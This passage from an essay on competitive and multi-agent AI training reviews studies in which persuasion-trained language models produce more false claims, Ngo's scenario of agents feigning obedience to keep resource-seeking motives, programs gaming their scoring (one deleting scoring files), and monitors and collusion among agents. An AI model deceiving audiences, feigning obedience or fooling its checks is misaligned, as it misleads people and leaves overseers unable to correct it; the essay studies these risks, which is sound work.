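El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become less honest when training rewards them for winning over an audience. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. Training worked as follows:

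1. The model writes two messages from the same source text, with its reasoning before each.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 audience members with different biographies. Each writes down its thoughts about the messages and chooses one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it.
4. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each audience member thought.

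El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version. After text feedback, Qwen won 50.5 per cent of the comparisons in sales, 53.0 per cent in elections and 57.5 per cent in social media. Llama won 55.9 per cent in sales, 54.9 per cent in elections and 52.4 per cent in social media. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of undesirable content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged, averaged over three runs.

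| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after text feedback | Llama before | Llama after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

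Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention its material. After training with text feedback, its pitch described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. In another example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

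Many of the changes are small in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 per cent, or about three more posts in every hundred. Misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose by 40 per cent, but that is about four more pitches among 1,024, and Qwen barely won more customers. In their headline result, El and Zou pair a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3 per cent gain had a 5.7 per cent rise in deception. The "increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of head-to-head choices instead of 50.

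El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models again won more often, but harmful content rose less consistently. On average, populist rhetoric rose by 19 per cent and misrepresentation by 18 per cent, while election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6 per cent. Seven of the 20 rates (for two models, two training methods and five kinds of content) fell, compared with two for the original audience.

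The gain in persuasion carried over to people. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches from Llama, the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. The test did not measure whether the false claims caused this preference.

The experiment is only weak evidence about arms races. Both competing messages came from the same model, the audience never learned to spot false claims, and training made a single pass through the data. El and Zou also trained every model on messages that the audience had preferred. Training on messages chosen at random, or by a judge who checked the facts, would show how much of the change came from rewarding winners.

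The clearest finding is that a reward for winning can work against a written instruction. Customers who see only two pitches cannot tell that a material described in one of them is invented, so the invention is not penalised. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish false claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. El and Zou also suggest using their checks during training to suppress bad behaviour, but Ofria's experience indicates that training could then favour messages that merely pass the checks.

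The models learned to write messages that an audience preferred, and some of those messages were false. This does not show that the models acquired a goal of deceiving people.

### Motives that might outlast training

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo worries that motives learned in multi-agent training could persist through later training. He imagines agents that spend a long time competing and cooperating in a simulated world, where motives that help in almost any situation, such as amassing resources and building coalitions, are rewarded repeatedly. Designers then briefly train one of these agents for a real job, such as running a company, in which it should not hoard resources for itself. The agent could lose the old motive, or it could keep it and work out that feigning obedience will bring more resources later. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it requires only one more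 inference, while losing the motive means undoing what long training has reinforced.

He proposes shaping the agents' motives earlier. People, or characters representing them, would give the agents instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions would often conflict with what the agents already wanted, so that the agents would be rewarded for the habit of obedience itself.

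A reader of the essay objected that agents might obey only because obedience helped them survive and gather resources, which would not solve the original problem. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped that starting obedience training early would make a large difference. Another reader pointed out that agents could gain by imitating the human voice and ordering others to bring food. Selection would then favour agents that distrusted any instruction not in the exact form they were used to.

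In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, Ngo adds that competition between people may have produced human deception, manipulation and desire for power, so systems trained only to answer questions might be safer. A reader replied that honesty also arose from life in groups. Another answered that honesty evolved because groups could penalize lying, and that an AI system dealing with people would not face this pressure. Ngo does not claim that all eight statements are true as written.

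Ngo's argument relies heavily on human evolution, where the role of rivalry is uncertain. The hide-and-seek agents could hardly reuse their building skills on a new task, so it is unclear whether any motives they had would transfer better. More general agents might be different. A direct test would train agents in competition, retrain them for an unrelated job and then check whether the old motives returned when obedience was no longer rewarded. Neither Ngo's essays nor El and Zou's experiment includes such a test.

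### What designers still control

Designers choose the game, the opponents and the world, and they decide when to stop. The best support for this point comes from Hughes and colleagues, who advocate open-ended AI but attribute the limits of POET and AdA to the range of environments the designers allowed.

But knowing the limits on what can happen does not let designers predict what will happen within them. Go has fixed rules, yet KataGo's developers did not foresee the ring attack. The limits may also be wider than designers think. GenProg's programs were supposed to produce output, but one of them could delete the files used to score it.

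Designers can correct a specification after an unexpected result, and this usually worked in the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected. In one exception, William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Correction also requires someone to notice the fault, which is easier in a simulation than after a system is acting in the world.

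Sheth and colleagues propose ways to act sooner. Designers could keep exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, or limit how much more complex each new product may be than the last. Simple monitors could screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. Some rules could stay fixed whatever else changed.

Each of these measures has a drawback. Staying close to known behaviour reduces novelty, and a complexity budget slows progress. Sheth and colleagues argue that no system can maximise speed, novelty and safety at once, though they illustrate this trade-off rather than prove it. They also suggest monitors that evolve alongside the system. This would start another arms race, in which either the monitors or the system could fall behind, or both could cycle through the same strategies.

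Designers have less control over agents that other people built. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which language models controlled simulated cars. The researchers trained one model on American rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. Pairs without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, and pairs with it failed in 31 of 40. Each model had learned the convention its designers chose, but the two conventions conflicted. The agents had a common interest in clearing the road, so a better specification of either one alone would not have been enough.

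Hammond and colleagues also cover conflict and collusion, and list selection pressures among the factors that make such failures more likely. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that some of the threats they described have since occurred among deployed agents. It adds that a group of agents may lack a safety property that every member has, such as being open to correction.

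Researchers also disagree about when to do safety work. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone can control the creativity of open-ended systems productively and predictably. Hughes and colleagues want researchers to answer such questions while building the systems, because the solutions may depend on the design. Sheth and colleagues want dedicated safety work to come before deployment, but they do not ask for broad limits on development, so the two positions differ less in practice than the title of their paper suggests.

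### Whether competition adds to the problem

Ordinary training also produces skills that nobody specified. An evolved player of the video game Q*bert, which had no learning rival, found a previously unknown bug that raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Ngo acknowledges that many of his arguments would apply to a single agent in a complex environment. The risks that Sheth and colleagues describe come mainly from continual novelty, whatever its source.

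Competition lets a participant gain by misleading a rival, which a solitary task does not. The robots that lit up beside the poison gained only because other robots followed blue lights. Deception does not require a competitor, since a test can also be fooled, as Ofria's was. But each rival is another potential target, and when a rival learns to avoid being misled, the others have a reason to find new ways to mislead it.

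Sheth and colleagues discuss two favourable views of many-agent training. One is that agents may settle into cooperation without outside control, to which they reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last over long periods or in looser conditions. The other is that open-ended search can make systems more robust by generating varied attacks for them to learn from. They accept this but argue that the same search can produce failures that are harder to predict.

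Natasha Jaques, who helped develop PAIRED, argues in her 2026 talk *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem* that safety training goes wrong when it treats users as a fixed environment. Because users adapt, she trains language models against attackers that also learn, and she says this can produce a provably safe model. Here competition helps designers find faults they could not have listed. Any such guarantee depends on which attacks it covers, and the Go programs trained to resist the ring attack still lost games to new versions of it.
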